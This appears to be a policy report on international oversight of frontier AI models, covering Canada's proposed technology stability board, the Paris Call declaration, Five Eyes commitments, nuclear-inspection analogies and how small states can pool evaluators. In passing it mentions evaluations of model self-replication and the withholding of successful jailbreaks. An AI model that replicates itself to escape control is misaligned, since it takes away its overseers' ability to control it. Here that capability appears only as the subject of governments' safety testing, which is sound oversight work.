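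Canada's idea is more specific. In September its prime minister, Mark Carney, said that a global body for technology along the lines of the Financial Stability Board would make sense. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, then discussed a "technology stability board" with other G7 ministers. The board would evaluate models before their release, according to *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (The Canadian Press, 2026). It did not yet exist on 3 December, when Solomon called the need for it urgent (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026).

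The comparison with finance is a poor fit for the announced purpose. The G20 countries set up the Financial Stability Board in 2009 to coordinate their regulators. It recommends standards and monitors whether members adopt them, but it has no legal power over members and leaves bank inspections to national supervisors, who act under national law. A technology board built the same way could compare findings from CAISI, AISI and the EU's AI Office. It would need the developer's consent or an American law to evaluate an unreleased American model itself, and Canada has not explained which it would seek.

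On 9 November a meeting in Paris produced a declaration that both governments and companies signed. The official text, Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and France's Mistral, as did four civil society organisations, among them Yoshua Bengio's LawZero. Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers were not on the list, which remains open to new signatories.

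In their first Paris commitment, the signatories agreed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which might hold test protocols, tools and results. They also recognised that the international network can help make results comparable. In the second commitment, they accepted safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities" throughout a model's life, with independent third-party evaluation. They also pledged to share warnings about serious incidents, according to *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026).

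The Paris Call does not give governments access either. It leaves open which authority is "competent" for a model built in one country and used in fifty, and OpenAI could reasonably argue that it is the American one. Still, two of the leading developers have endorsed independent evaluation throughout a model's life, which includes the period before release. A government negotiating with either company can cite that sentence.

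Only one of the four statements had American backing, and it came earlier. Security ministers from the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August. In their communiqué, *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (Australian Department of Home Affairs, 2026), they committed to work with industry on "timely access to frontier models". They also discussed which characteristics of a model might call for extra government scrutiny.

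The stated purposes of that access are secure innovation and stronger cyber security, so it more clearly covers defenders who use a model than inspectors who examine one. The communiqué also does not bind companies or create a procedure. Six days after the meeting, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI.

### What gets nuclear inspectors through the door

Proposals for an AI inspectorate can be compared with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. States agree by treaty to admit its inspectors. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires members without nuclear weapons to accept the agency's safeguards. A state declares its uranium and plutonium, and inspectors measure them, take samples and install cameras and seals. If a state breaks its safeguards agreement,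 the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council.

No such treaty exists for AI, and the bargain behind the nuclear one would be hard to copy. States without nuclear weapons accepted inspection in return for help with civilian nuclear technology and a promise by the nuclear powers to work towards disarmament. The treaty does not require the five recognised nuclear powers, which include the United States and China, to accept the same inspections, though all five voluntarily let the agency into some civilian sites. The frontier AI companies that most need inspecting are in the United States and China, and an agreement modelled on the nuclear treaty would exempt both countries from mandatory inspection.

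Nuclear inspectors can also weigh the material they monitor. The agency treats about 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, and inspectors can check whether any is missing from a store. A model's weights fit on a few disks and can be copied without removing the original. AI chips are the nearest equivalent to plutonium, which is why Sastry and colleagues suggested overseeing computing power. Counting chips can help inspectors detect that somebody has trained a large model, but not whether the model can attack a power grid.

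Even a treaty right to inspect has failed when a state was determined to hide something. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites. In response, the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol in 1997, which requires states that accept it to admit inspectors to other places, often with 24 hours' notice. An AI inspectorate limited to released models would have the same gap as the earlier inspections, because companies use their most capable models internally before releasing them. The IAEA could also report but not stop North Korea's actions when the country expelled inspectors in 2002, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

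A looser arrangement is the Open Skies Treaty, which let states fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. The Irish Times' *A global pact to keep AI in check* (2024) reports a proposal to apply the idea to AI, with each side keeping its models secret but telling the other what they can do. Neither side would have to hand over weights, but each would rely on the other's honesty, whereas Open Skies flights collected photographs directly. Open Skies also depended on reciprocity, and the United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021. A country with no frontier model has no comparable secret to offer, so the arrangement would suit Washington and Beijing better than anyone else. Other governments would benefit only if the two shared what they learned, as Open Skies members could obtain photographs from one another's flights.

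### Objections to a shared body

The American government opposes the idea in principle. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States rejects any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). Washington has also urged partners to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Bello. An executive order of 29 September gives the two terms the same meaning. She argues that if every AI system counts as superintelligent, the word can no longer mark the point at which a model needs closer checks.

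A body without the United States could not enter American laboratories, but it could test every open-weight model, including the Chinese ones, and publish results that come from neither the United States nor China. Its members could also bargain as one market. Twenty countries that each account for 0.5% of a developer's sales make up 10% together. A fine of 3% of worldwide turnover equals six years of sales in one of these countries but less than four months of sales in all twenty, so the developer would have much more to lose by leaving. This works only if members keep to their shared demand when a company offers one of them early access in return for dropping it. The US government might also retaliate on the company's behalf.

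The United States is also less opposed than the speech suggests. It remains in the network, and CAISI has tested models with AISI. Washington evidently accepts technical cooperation with allies as long as nobody else can give orders to American companies. Proposals that start with shared methods and incident reports therefore have a better chance than ones that start with inspection.

Leaks are a more practical worry. If each of ten institutes had a 2% chance of leaking a secret in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be:

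1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

With 30 institutes it would be about 45%. Developers have good reason not to give such a group their weights, and so do agencies not to share classified questions with it. One shared team in a secure building would be less risky than 30 separate teams, and secure hardware could prevent even that team from accessing the weights or the questions.

Members can also share less. According to the UK AI Security Institute, Canada's institute recommends being open about an evaluation's purpose and method but withholding weapons and cyber test data, as well as successful jailbreaks. The public repository planned in Paris needs a similar rule even for harmless questions, because the network's guidance advises keeping questions or answers private so that they do not end up in training data. The Paris Call provides for publishing non-sensitive findings, but an inspector who finds that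 a model can help make a virus needs a confidential way to tell the governments at risk.

Many existing bodies also do overlapping work. The Paris Call names as its forerunners the G7's Hiroshima process, the company commitments made in Seoul, a G7 meeting in Evian, a UN Security Council meeting and the Finnish and Norwegian appeal. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* argued early on that the network should be able to explain how it differs from existing initiatives. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) recommended that the network concentrate on work that gains from collaboration.

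Some duplication is useful. Japan and Australia reran parts of Singapore's tests to see whether a different computing set-up changed the results, and Chinese laboratories that examined the same models reached opposite verdicts on self-replication. A single test would not have shown that the verdict depended on the tester. Duplication is more wasteful when ten institutes ask a developer for the same three weeks of early access, or translate the same questions separately. France's institute advises evaluators with few resources to begin by asking which decision a test will inform and what result would change it. If the network followed this advice, it would probably run fewer general benchmarks and more tests of a particular model before a particular decision.

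### Pooled inspectors or one trusted tester

A small state can join a common team or rely on an established one. Australia has begun by relying on AISI. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) describes an agreement, signed in May 2026, under which Australia's new AI Safety Institute and AISI will share information about emerging capabilities and risks and how to test for them. AISI started several years earlier, and developers may prefer to deal with one tester they know.

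But a partner that relies on AISI is also bound by AISI's limits. AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1 in September, so it had no early findings on that model to share. It also chooses its tests based on British priorities, and a confidentiality agreement with the developer may limit what it can tell the Australian government.

The Nordic and Baltic countries could try pooling their specialists. Norway will make the safety of frontier AI its main focus when it chairs their cooperation on digital policy in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). Five specialists from each of the eight countries would make a team of 40, slightly larger than the EU unit that evaluated models when the AI Act's enforcement began. The team could cover languages that AISI does not test and would not depend on one government's relations with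 Washington. But it would start without access to any unreleased model, and the eight governments would have to agree on what to test and who may read the results.

The two options work well in sequence. A country could first send a few specialists to work at AISI or a similar institute, then bring them home to join a regional team. Meanwhile, it should ask the institute it relies on for the right to submit its own test questions, results broken down by language, and prompt notice when the institute loses access to a model. Developers are less likely to object to these requests. The country should also keep at least one small team that can run tests itself. A set of ten tasks, like Kenya's on fraud, would be a reasonable size for a first attempt.
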